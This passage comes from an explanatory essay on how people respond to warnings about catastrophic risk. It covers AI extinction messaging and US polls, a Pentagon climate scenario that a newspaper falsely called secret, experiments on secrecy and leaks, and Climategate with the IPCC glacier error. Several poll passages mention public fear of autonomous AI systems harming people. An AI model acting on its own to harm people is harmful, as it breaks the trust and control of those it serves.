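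A second possible explanation is that people misjudge exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every seven months, it grows roughly 380-fold in five years, but someone who expects the same absolute gain every seven months will predict less than a tenfold increase. This bias is well established, and it could make a short timetable to very powerful AI sound absurd. But it should also weaken warnings that AI will take people's jobs, because those depend on future progress too, yet jobs was the winning theme. To test the explanation directly, researchers could show half the participants a correct growth curve before the extinction message and measure whether it made the message more persuasive.

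The third proposed explanation, a lack of personal reference, fits the ranking best. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most adults have a job or a child, or know somebody who does, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, even though far fewer Americans have experienced a chemical attack than unfair pay. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the scores for the weapons messages.

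Simpler explanations are also possible. The paper cites surveys in which the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely, and people who hold that view have good reason to prefer the message about jobs. Others may believe the warning but doubt that a petition could stop human extinction. Psychologists have studied this kind of doubt for decades, mainly with health warnings.

### Fear appeals and the need for a remedy

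A fear appeal describes a threat in order to persuade people to act. The best-known account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In the model, readers first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them, and they stop paying attention if either answer is reassuring. If the threat seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. Readers who believe both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear, for example by denying the problem or avoiding the subject.

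*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that told people an action would work had larger effects, but messages that didn't say this still had some effect. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached the stricter conclusion that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people also had a remedy they believed in. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the effectiveness of the remedy, and that measured behaviour instead of intentions. Six qualified. The two findings are compatible if fear alone can change what people say in a questionnaire but rarely what they do. Six studies are not many, though, and the benefit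 of adding a remedy is better established than the claim that fear is useless without one.

Applying fear-appeal theory to AI requires some care, because a voter who writes to her representative has almost no effect on the risk of extinction, whereas a smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer. The voter's response to a warning probably depends on whether she thinks governments could reduce the danger and would do so if enough people asked. A report that recommends licences or safety tests offers a remedy, but a headline that quotes only the threat leaves it out. The outlets that made the Gladstone warning conditional on AI remaining unregulated may have put off opponents of regulation, but according to fear-appeal theory, the same condition could make other readers more willing to act. No published experiment on AI seems to have compared these two effects.

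### The Center for AI Safety statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the most famous statement about extinction from AI. In a single sentence, it declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no remedy. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

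The sentence gives no probability, so a signatory who thinks the risk is 1% might agree with it as readily as one who thinks it is 50%. Agreement therefore measures support for making the risk a policy priority more than belief that extinction is likely.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects results from two surveys that used the same statement about AI, which included the word "extinction". In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The difference could come from age, education, timing or how the surveys recruited people. Neither survey gave a random half of its respondents a version without "extinction", so they don't measure the word's effect on agreement.

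Google searches are a rough measure of attention, though not of belief. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked from a very low base when the statement came out, and the Bletchley Park summit later that year had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered Adam Raine's suicide. This suggests that the statement did not create lasting public interest in regulation.

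### An hour of argument at Harvard

A longer argument might change beliefs more than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares had the audience answer the same anonymous questions before and after.

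Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because people chose among seven wide ranges and the middle answer moved into the next one. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

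Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised theirs and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

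This audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and was ten times as pessimistic at the start as the median AI researcher in an earlier survey with a similar question. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present, perhaps including some who left early because they were unconvinced. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with what they had just heard. The event shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried during an hour of discussion. It is weak evidence of how a government report would affect a taxpayer who comes across it, or of what the audience believed a month later.

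### What Americans believed in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that within days a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies said publicly that there was a more than one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. These warnings came from insiders rather than a commissioned report, but they gave pollsters a reason to ask about extinction directly.

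Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds of the more than 2,000 adults surveyed by the political news site Politico saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the figure at 63%. Both headlines refer to fear, although the question was about risk. About 17% thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", and 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent.

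In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That statement is easy to agree with because "could potentially" includes very unlikely events. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published earlier that year, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Only 27% of them thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

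| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May to June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
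| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

This table can't show whether opinion changed, because the polls used different questions and answer options, and The Argument surveyed registered voters instead of all adults. Those differences could explain why belief in AI doom appears to halve by early summer and then more than double in the first three rows.

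YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which allows a better comparison. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a November poll of 1,989 adults, 43% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults a year later, which used almost the same wording. YouGov then recorded a rise after March 2025. The Gladstone report appeared between the first two surveys, so there is no sign that it caused a lasting rise in concern, although it could have slowed a fall that had other causes.

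By September 2026, ideology had become a much better predictor of concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% three years later. Almost all of the increase came from liberals, which would be surprising if alarming news affected everyone who saw it in the same way. Liberals may have seen different coverage or trusted different messengers, but the trend alone does not show which explanation is correct.

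The size of the political gap also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and equal shares of each group were almost certain of disaster. The gap was larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The two sides seem to agree more about whether AI could be catastrophic than about how serious its risks are.

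### Belief without priority

Far fewer people treat AI as an important political issue than believe it could be catastrophic. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The phrase "don't care" in Jain's headline is too strong, because a voter can care a great deal about her third issue. But a sponsor that judges a report's success by whether people accept the danger should expect this gap between belief and salience.

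Fear-appeal theory offers one explanation, which is that people who see a serious threat and nobody competent to deal with it may well turn their attention to something else. Americans broadly support a remedy but have less faith in the people who would have to deliver it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a survey in which people had little confidence in either political party to manage AI. People may also just find rent and medical bills more urgent, and these polls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

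Support for drastic action depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. A sponsor that wanted to show public support for a ban could report a much higher figure by leaving out the middle option.

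When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI systems. Extinction language often doesn't distinguish between these dangers, so two readers equally alarmed by the same headline may imagine different disasters and want different laws.

### Should experts raise unlikely catastrophes at all?

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has defended the practice. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argues that wrongly dismissing a real catastrophic risk does far more harm than investigating an imaginary one, which only wastes some time and money. But researchers who raise strange possibilities can lose their colleagues' respect, so the scientific community probably hears too few such warnings.

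The basic reasoning fits in one line. If a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, an investigation that would prevent it is worth its cost C when

p × L > C.

If a hypothetical disaster would cause a $100 billion loss and investigating it would cost $10 million, the investigation is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. An expert could therefore think the disaster very unlikely and still be right to speak up.

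Critics can reply that if L is the end of humanity, almost any value of p, even an invented one, will justify almost any C. The argument therefore depends on p being more than a guess, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it for AI. C is also larger than the price of a study, because it includes the attention a warning takes up and the credibility experts lose if people come to see the warning as a false alarm.

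Critics of AI extinction talk argue that speculation about future systems draws attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies by making their products sound more powerful. Hoes and Gilardi cite two examples from 2023, a Nature editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* and an article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, *AI Causes Real Harm*. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim about attention, at least among ordinary readers. As for the claim about companies, 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt. That minority is large enough to matter to a government that relies on those companies for evidence.

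Price's argument best supports investigating unlikely dangers and publishing the results. It gives much less support to a headline that drops "in the worst case", because readers who are told only the size of the loss don't know how likely it is.

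## Leaked and secret reports: the Pentagon climate scenario and the experiments

On 22 February 2004 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, claimed that US defence chiefs had suppressed a secret report on climate change. The report was real and its contents were frightening, but it was unclassified, and the business magazine Fortune had published an abridged version about a month earlier with the Pentagon's agreement. Because the Observer presented as a leak a document that the Pentagon was willing to hand out, the case helps to separate the effect of calling a report leaked from the effect of an actual leak.

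### A scenario about an ocean current

The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, sponsored the report. Its director, Andrew Marshall, was 82 and had spent three decades looking for distant threats to the United States. He commissioned Peter Schwartz, a former head of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, and Doug Randall, his colleague at the Californian consultancy Global Business Network. The firm specialised in scenarios, detailed imagined futures that planners use to test their preparations. The Pentagon paid about $100,000, according to the Associated Press.

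Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications*, imagined that global warming would shut down the Atlantic current that keeps northern Europe mild. The current carries warm, salty water north. As the water cools, it becomes denser, sinks and flows back south, which draws more warm water north. Fresh water is less dense than salt water, so if melting ice and heavier rain diluted the North Atlantic enough, the surface water would no longer sink and the current would slow or stop. Warming could then make parts of the northern hemisphere colder.

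Schwartz and Randall based the details on a cold period that began about 8,200 years ago and lasted roughly a century. In their scenario, the current collapses in 2010. Over the next ten years, average temperatures fall by up to 6°F (3.3°C) in Europe and 5°F (2.8°C) in Asia and North America, while rainfall in northern Europe drops by nearly 30%. Hungry countries then start to fight, with skirmishes within the European Union in 2015, a Franco-German clash over the Rhine in 2022 and a Chinese civil war in 2025.

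The first page of the Pentagon report describes its scenario as "not the most likely" but "plausible". The report also includes warnings from the climate scientists interviewed for it that the changes would most likely affect a few regions instead of the whole globe and might be considerably smaller. The summary calls the risk of abrupt climate change "uncertain and quite possibly small", and a later passage calls the security consequences "only hypothetical".

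Other passages are much less cautious. In a caption to a graph of ocean salinity, Schwartz and Randall wrote that a collapse of the current "may be imminent". Near the end they suggested that the right question about abrupt climate change was when it would happen, not whether it would. They supported this with the geological record, which they thought might contain as many as eight rapid cooling episodes in the past 730,000 years. That is one every 91,000 years or so. If such episodes came at random, the chance of one starting in any given decade would be

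10 / 91,250 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 9,000.

They believed that warming had raised the odds well above this, and it may have, but the historical record alone gives little reason to expect a collapse in 2010.

Schwartz and Randall never gave a probability of their own, so readers had to choose between "quite possibly small" and "may be imminent". The dated, present-tense story also reads much like a forecast. They said openly that they wanted to "dramatize" what climate change could do to an unprepared society, and they did it well. Their writing made it easier for newspapers to later treat the scenario as a prediction.

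### The same report, first unclassified and then secret

In *The Pentagon's Weather Nightmare*, published in Fortune, Stipp (2004) told readers that the report was unclassified, that the Pentagon had agreed to share it and that it "doesn't pretend to be a forecast". His abridged version of the report kept the phrase "quite possibly small". But his first paragraph compared the climate risk to al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001, and he left out both of the scientists' cautions. He also treated the sponsor's interest as news in itself, writing that Marshall's concern "may signal a sea change in the debate".

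The Observer's headline, which Monthly Review's *The Pentagon and Climate Change* reproduces, was "Now the Pentagon Tells Bush: Climate Change Will Destroy Us". Nearly every part of it was wrong. Two consultants, not the Pentagon, had written the report, and a spokesman for Marshall told AP that it would not even go to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, let alone the president. The headline also used "will" where the report had used "plausible".

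The Observer article itself described a "secret report, suppressed by U.S. defense chiefs", as quoted in VOA's *Pentagon Downplays Climate Change Report It Commissioned* (2004). According to AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004), the newspaper also said officials had censored the report because global warming might become an issue in that year's presidential election.

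AFP, the French news agency, both spread and questioned the claim in dispatches dated the same day. A dispatch from London, AFP (2004), opened with "a secret report prepared by the Pentagon" and said that defence chiefs had covered it up for four months. The Washington dispatch described a report that the Pentagon had commissioned, and attributed the charge of censorship to the Observer. The four months may be only the gap between October 2003, the date on the report's cover, and the Observer's article. Fortune's version was already in print during the last of those months, and beSpacific dates the public release of the full text to early February.

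Anyone who looked could find this out quickly. By the day after the Observer's story appeared, Sealey (2004), in *Rumsfeld's weather report*, had pointed readers of the online magazine Salon to it, then come across Fortune's story and added that. A reader had also sent her a link to a downloadable copy of the report.

Coverage of the report also added claims that its text did not contain. Grist's *Apocalyptic Pentagon report on global warming could spur action on Capitol Hill* (2004) corrected the Observer's "erroneous claim" of secrecy, but repeated that global warming could pose a threat "greater than terrorism". Greenpeace used a similar comparison in a headline. Schwartz and Randall did not mention terrorism. They also did not estimate a death toll. The Observer wrote of a catastrophe taking "millions of lives", which is at least a fair inference from a scenario in which war, famine and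 disease shrink the world's population.

The claim of secrecy changed the frame more than any exaggeration did. Schwartz and Randall presented the problem as a country unprepared for sudden cooling. They recommended better climate models, secure supplies of food and water, rehearsed emergency responses and research into ways of controlling the climate. The Observer added a second problem by accusing the government of hiding the truth from voters, a charge readers can judge without knowing anything about oceans. The London dispatch then connected the "leak" to President Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Schwartz and Randall called emission controls worthwhile but did not include them among their seven recommendations.

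### What the Pentagon and the authors replied

According to VOA, the Pentagon denied suppressing anything, gave copies to reporters who asked, and stressed that the report was speculative. VOA added that the report clearly attributed its views to its two authors, but the copy in the Defense Department's technical archive has no such disclaimer. If other copies also lacked it, journalists had one less reason to distinguish the consultants' views from the Pentagon's.

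Marshall's own statement, that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation", was an odd defence because it accepted the newspapers' word "predicts". His spokesman, Daniel Hetlage, told AP that the report had not fully met Marshall's needs and that work on it had run from October to February. But the report is dated October, and Stipp had described it as complete by late 2003. Declining to forward a disappointing report is very different from suppressing it, but to someone who already suspected a cover-up, the conflicting dates and the news that the report would never reach Rumsfeld must have looked like confirmation.

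Randall and Schwartz, who wrote the scenario, also disagreed with the Observer, but with different emphases. *U.S.: Climate change could cause global woe* (Borenstein, 2004) quotes Randall calling the scenario "an unlikely event" and an exercise in thinking the unthinkable. Schwartz told Borenstein "I did not write an impossible scenario" and said it could play out within five to fifteen years. The word "plausible" fits both statements, so using it commits a writer to very little.

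Opponents of climate policy used Schwartz's denials. *Climate Alarmists Misrepresent Pentagon Report*, published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, quotes him as saying that the report was neither "a repressed secret report" nor "a prediction of imminent doom". Both denials were accurate. But the article also claims, without a source, that Pentagon planners thought the scenario about as likely as a Martian invasion, and it says that the report contained no references, although it has footnotes.

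The false label seems to have brought attention. Fortune's coverage had already caused surprise in Washington, but VOA credited the Observer with heightening interest, and Grist described the Observer's story as "swirling through blogs and listservs". An adviser to Senator Joe Lieberman told Grist that the report added "a powerful new voice" to the debate in Congress, and a White House environmental spokeswoman said she hadn't read it. But the adviser's remark is about the Pentagon's name, and would make equal sense if nobody had called the report secret.

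It is unknown whether ordinary readers became more worried about the climate. Polls from later in 2004 would not separate the effect of the coverage from that of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood disaster film about abrupt climate change that came out that summer. The coverage did cause lasting confusion. In 2020, when the scenario's first cold decade would have been ending, bloggers were still arguing about it as if it had been a forecast. Daily Kos' *New Decade of Denial Begins With Same Old Dishonesty* defended the report as a thought experiment, but admitted that the Observer had misleadingly portrayed it as a prediction of calamity.

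### The secrecy heuristic

Readers of Fortune and the Observer learned about the same document under opposite labels. Comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the label's effect, since they lived in different countries, chose different publications and read different articles. To isolate that effect, researchers have to keep the text the same and randomly assign who sees the word "secret".

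*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested how people weigh secret and public information about American foreign policy. In the first experiment, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, which advises the president. They took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper, chosen at random, had once been classified and that the other had always been public. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' article in The New York Times, reports that most participants thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better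 reasoned. Because either paper could carry the label, the quality of the writing cannot explain the result.

Participants in that experiment saw a secret paper and a public one side by side, which may have encouraged them to use the label as a tiebreaker. The third experiment avoided this problem by having everyone read only one document, a 1978 memo in which members of the National Security Council discussed selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some participants were told that the memo had been secret and for the council's exclusive use, and others that it had always been public. Those who thought it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate. They also judged the council's decisions, which they believed were based on the memo, to be wiser.

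This is closer to the position of a newspaper reader, who usually sees one document with one label. But in these experiments, officials had classified the documents in the normal way, used them, and later released them under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody had leaked or suppressed them. Participants may have reasoned that a paper officials kept to themselves must have contained valuable intelligence. That reasoning works less well for a climate scenario by outside consultants who drew on published scientific research. Applying the secrecy heuristic to the Observer's readers is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since the newspaper presented the report as a defence secret.

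The intelligence analysis blog Sources and Methods (2013) suggested that the heuristic probably affects intelligence professionals and decision-makers as well. If it does, a "secret" label could influence officials more than newspaper readers, because officials read such documents every day. But officials also know better than most people that classified documents can be dull, which might weaken the effect.

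### Is it a mistake to trust secret documents more?

Travers and his colleagues call the pattern a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and argue that people inflate the value of information "simply because it is secret". Some commenters on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier on Security, 2013) disagreed. Nicholas Bohm pointed out that governments defend secrecy by saying it lets officials speak frankly. If so, the public can reasonably expect once-secret papers to be franker than those meant for publication. Nicholas Weaver added that the writer of a secret document can draw on all public sources as well as secret ones.

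Their argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a reader believes that half of all government memos are accurate, and that officials classify 30% of the accurate ones but only 20% of the inaccurate ones. Once she learns that a memo was secret, she should put the probability that it is accurate at

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 60%.

She has moved from 50% to 60% without making any error. In the experiments, the researchers assigned the label at random, so it carried no information about the documents, but the participants could not have known that.

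The experiments show that whoever controls the label can change how good a document seems, but they do not prove that people are irrational. The inference in the example depends on the label being true and on accurate documents being more likely to carry it. The Observer's label was false. With a real leak, the reader also has to consider who chose the document and why, since someone who wants to embarrass a government will not pick a typical memo.

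The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) recalls that people who normally doubted American officials believed those officials' private cables without question once WikiLeaks had published them. It quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner's summary of their logic: "If it was secret, then it must be true."

A Stanford study examined something closer to unauthorised disclosure than the fighter-jet papers did. It found that leaked emails seemed more credible than other anonymously sourced information. But that other information is a fairly weak benchmark, because readers have to trust a journalist's judgement of somebody they cannot identify, whereas an email appears to show a person's own words. The result doesn't imply that a leaked report would seem more credible than the same report on a government website.

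### What a leak does to the people it exposes

Officials care about public trust as well as whether readers believe a document. The 2026 preprint *The Damaging Effect of Leaks* describes a survey experiment with 2,208 people in Switzerland that measured trust in a politician and in the way a policy came about.

Participants read a short, openly fictional news item about a minister's bill to change the limits on air pollution. In every version, the federal environment office had drafted the bill with either university scientists, environmental associations or industry associations. Depending on the version, the minister announced the collaboration at a press conference, a newspaper learned of it through a freedom of information request, or a newspaper saw leaked internal documents. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how trustworthy the minister and the drafting process seemed.

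The table shows the change in trust compared with the press conference. It combines the estimates in the *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, which adjust for respondents' education, income, general trust in government and other characteristics.

| Respondents | Trust in | Leak | Freedom of information request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Minister | −0.69 | +0.05 |
| | Drafting process | −0.76 | 0.00 |
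| Intended to vote for the minister's party | Minister | −1.03 | −0.63 |
| | Drafting process | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| All others | Minister | −0.65 | +0.13 |
| | Drafting process | −0.72 | +0.09 |

A leak lowered trust in the minister by about 7% of the scale's range, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 2 points either way. Newspapers broke the story in both the leak and the freedom of information versions, but only the leak lowered trust overall, so hearing the news from a journalist instead of the minister cannot fully explain the drop. Respondents who trusted the media more did not react differently to the leak.

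The leak hurt the minister even among people who intended to vote for the minister's party. The estimated loss was larger among them than among other people, although there were too few of them to be confident about the difference. Supporters also seem to have disliked the freedom of information version, which had no apparent effect on everyone else. They may expect a minister from their own party to volunteer such information.

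The way the news came out affected trust at least as much as its content. When the minister openly announced that industry associations had helped to write a pollution bill, trust in the minister was about 0.25 points lower than when the collaborators were scientists. When a leak revealed the uncontroversial fact that the collaborators were scientists, trust fell by 0.70 points. According to the preprint's abstract, leaks did more damage when the information was controversial, but the results in the appendix give this mixed support. Trust in the drafting process fell by a further 0.34 points when a leak revealed industry's role, but the standard error was 0.25, so this could easily be chance.

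The experiment's wording complicates the result. The German text attributed the disclosure to a *Datenleck*, a data leak inside the federal administration, and the French text used the equivalent phrase. Readers could take this to mean poor computer security rather than a deliberate leak by a civil servant acting on conscience. Some may therefore have lost trust because the administration seemed incompetent, a reason that would not apply to a minister whose adviser had quietly passed a report to a newspaper.

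The other is that many participants did not take in how the information had emerged. Afterwards, 66% picked the right answer from three options. If those who didn't know guessed at random, the share *x* who really remembered satisfies

x + (1 − x) / 3 = 0.66,

so only about half did. An effect that appears although half the readers missed the cue is probably larger among those who noticed it. But recall was worst in the freedom of information version, which makes the finding of no effect there less reassuring for governments than it looks.

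Leaks don't harm every institution. A 2023 study found that they had no effect on the legitimacy of the US Supreme Court. Legitimacy here means people's acceptance of a court's right to decide, which is normally harder to change than their opinion of a minister they have just read about in a fictional article. The body that commissions a risk report could resemble either the court or the minister. A long-established academy may have built up goodwill that a small government office lacks.

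### Believing the document and distrusting the officials

Secrecy improved readers' opinions in the American studies and a leak damaged them in the Swiss one, mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. In the American studies, Travers and colleagues mainly asked about the quality of a document. The Swiss researchers asked about a politician and a process, and their two trust questions did not cover whether the leaked papers seemed accurate. A leak can make a document more believable and the officials behind it less trustworthy. Since a revelation does little harm if nobody believes it, the first effect may even contribute to the second.

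This explanation is incomplete, because participants in the Taiwan memo experiment also judged officials, and secrecy made those officials look wiser. The most likely reason for the difference is that the council had used its secret information to make a decision and later released it lawfully, while the Swiss minister had lost control of internal papers. Readers may admire officials who know things the public doesn't, but resent officials caught keeping things from the public. No single experiment has compared the two situations, so this is an interpretation.

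The Observer's story belongs with the second kind. It portrayed officials who had buried a warning instead of acting on it. If the experimental results carry over, its readers would have rated the climate scenario higher, and the Bush administration lower, than Fortune's readers did. The story also relied on readers holding an unusual pair of beliefs, that the Pentagon was competent enough to be right about the climate and dishonest enough to hide its findings. People can hold both if they judge competence and honesty separately, but that makes a single survey question about "trust in the Pentagon" almost useless.

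These experiments used emails, fighter-jet memos and a Swiss pollution bill that contained no warning of disaster, so none of them tested a commissioned risk report. The finding about documents probably applies best to reports on security threats, where readers already assume that governments know more than they publish. Secrecy could have the opposite effect on a careful reader of a scientific report, because outside experts haven't been able to check the work. The finding about officials may apply more widely, since resentment of concealment doesn't depend much on the subject.

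Leaks can also affect beliefs through the coverage they attract. Leaked texts from trade negotiations drew more negative coverage than official releases did. This may be partly because people tend to leak texts they object to. But a journalist with a leaked document can also write about its concealment, and can publish before the government has prepared an explanation, whereas an official release usually comes with a summary and a press officer.

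Real cases vary in how secret the material was. Time had an early copy of the Gladstone report with the authors' cooperation, which is normal publicity. The climate scientists' emails that appeared online in 2009, and a leaked assessment of COVID-19's origin, became public without their owners' permission. The Pentagon scenario was already public when the Observer called it secret, so the newspaper's readers could later discover that the label was false. Neither the American nor the Swiss researchers appear to have tested how such a discovery affects belief. Readers might stop giving the report extra credence, or they might start to doubt both the newspaper and the warning.

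## The 2009 climate email leak and the glacier error

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, which agree on the scope of its reports and nominate scientists to write them. In November 2009, someone published private emails by climate scientists, many of whom had contributed to IPCC reports, and critics used them to attack the scientists' honesty. In January 2010, the panel admitted that its 2007 report contained a poorly supported claim about Himalayan glaciers, which cast doubt on its competence.

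### Emails that exposed the authors

Somebody breached a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in England, and more than a thousand emails and other documents appeared online. Sceptics soon called the affair "Climategate". In the most notorious email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures inferred from some tree rings, not in thermometer readings, and Jones said critics had taken his words out of context.

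Other emails were harder to explain away. In one, described in a Guardian article that Common Dreams (2010) republished, the climate scientist Keith Briffa asked a colleague to help him reject a paper submitted to a journal he edited, although reviewers are supposed to be independent. Michael Mann, a leading American climate scientist, suggested that colleagues stop submitting papers to a journal that had published an attack on his work, but he denied trying to stifle legitimate criticism. In 1999 Briffa had complained of "pressure to present a nice tidy story" in the next IPCC report. A hostile reader could take this complaint as proof that the IPCC distorted the evidence, while a friendly one could reply that Briffa was arguing for caution.

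The Observer's story about the Pentagon climate scenario had accused officials of hiding a warning, but the East Anglia leak exposed the private emails of people who had helped to write one. In experiments, a "secret" label made documents seem more accurate. If leaks have the same effect, a leaked warning should make the danger seem more real. Private emails may also seem unusually candid, but they are evidence about the people who wrote them, so a reader who thinks they show misconduct has a reason to doubt the published warning.

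The two kinds of leak also call for different remedies. A government accused of burying a report can publish it so people can judge the whole report. A thousand emails contain no single argument, so most people rely on whoever chooses the quotations. The scientists could release more emails, but they also needed someone else to vouch for them.

### How 2035 entered the IPCC report

The glacier claim was in a 938-page volume on the effects of climate change. It gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this with a projection that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Their actual area was about 33,000 square kilometres.

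*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010), a letter to Science by four glaciologists, traced the first sentence through a chain of weak sources. The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which cited a 1999 article in the magazine New Scientist, which described an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. The study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. Hasnain denies ever giving one, and told The Christian Science Monitor (*Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035*) that he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier but had not asked for a correction because it was not in a scientific journal.

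The second sentence seems to come from a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who was writing about all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350.

Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, found a more likely direct source for both sentences, an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine Down to Earth. The wording is almost identical, and so is a table of retreating glaciers that contains a revealing mistake. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, a period of 121 years, which gives

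2,840 / 121 ≈ 23 metres a year.

The magazine and the IPCC both gave the wrong figure of 135 metres, which comes from dividing by 21, while the WWF report gave the correct one. Banerjee and Collins suspect that one IPCC author copied the magazine's text and another later added the WWF report as a source, but they call this speculation.

The IPCC had several chances to correct the error. David Saltz, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University, pointed out the contradiction in the second draft: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University told them that some glaciers in the western Himalayas might be growing, and they replied that they couldn't get the papers she had suggested. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who was writing for another part of the assessment, says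 he warned the IPCC in 2006.

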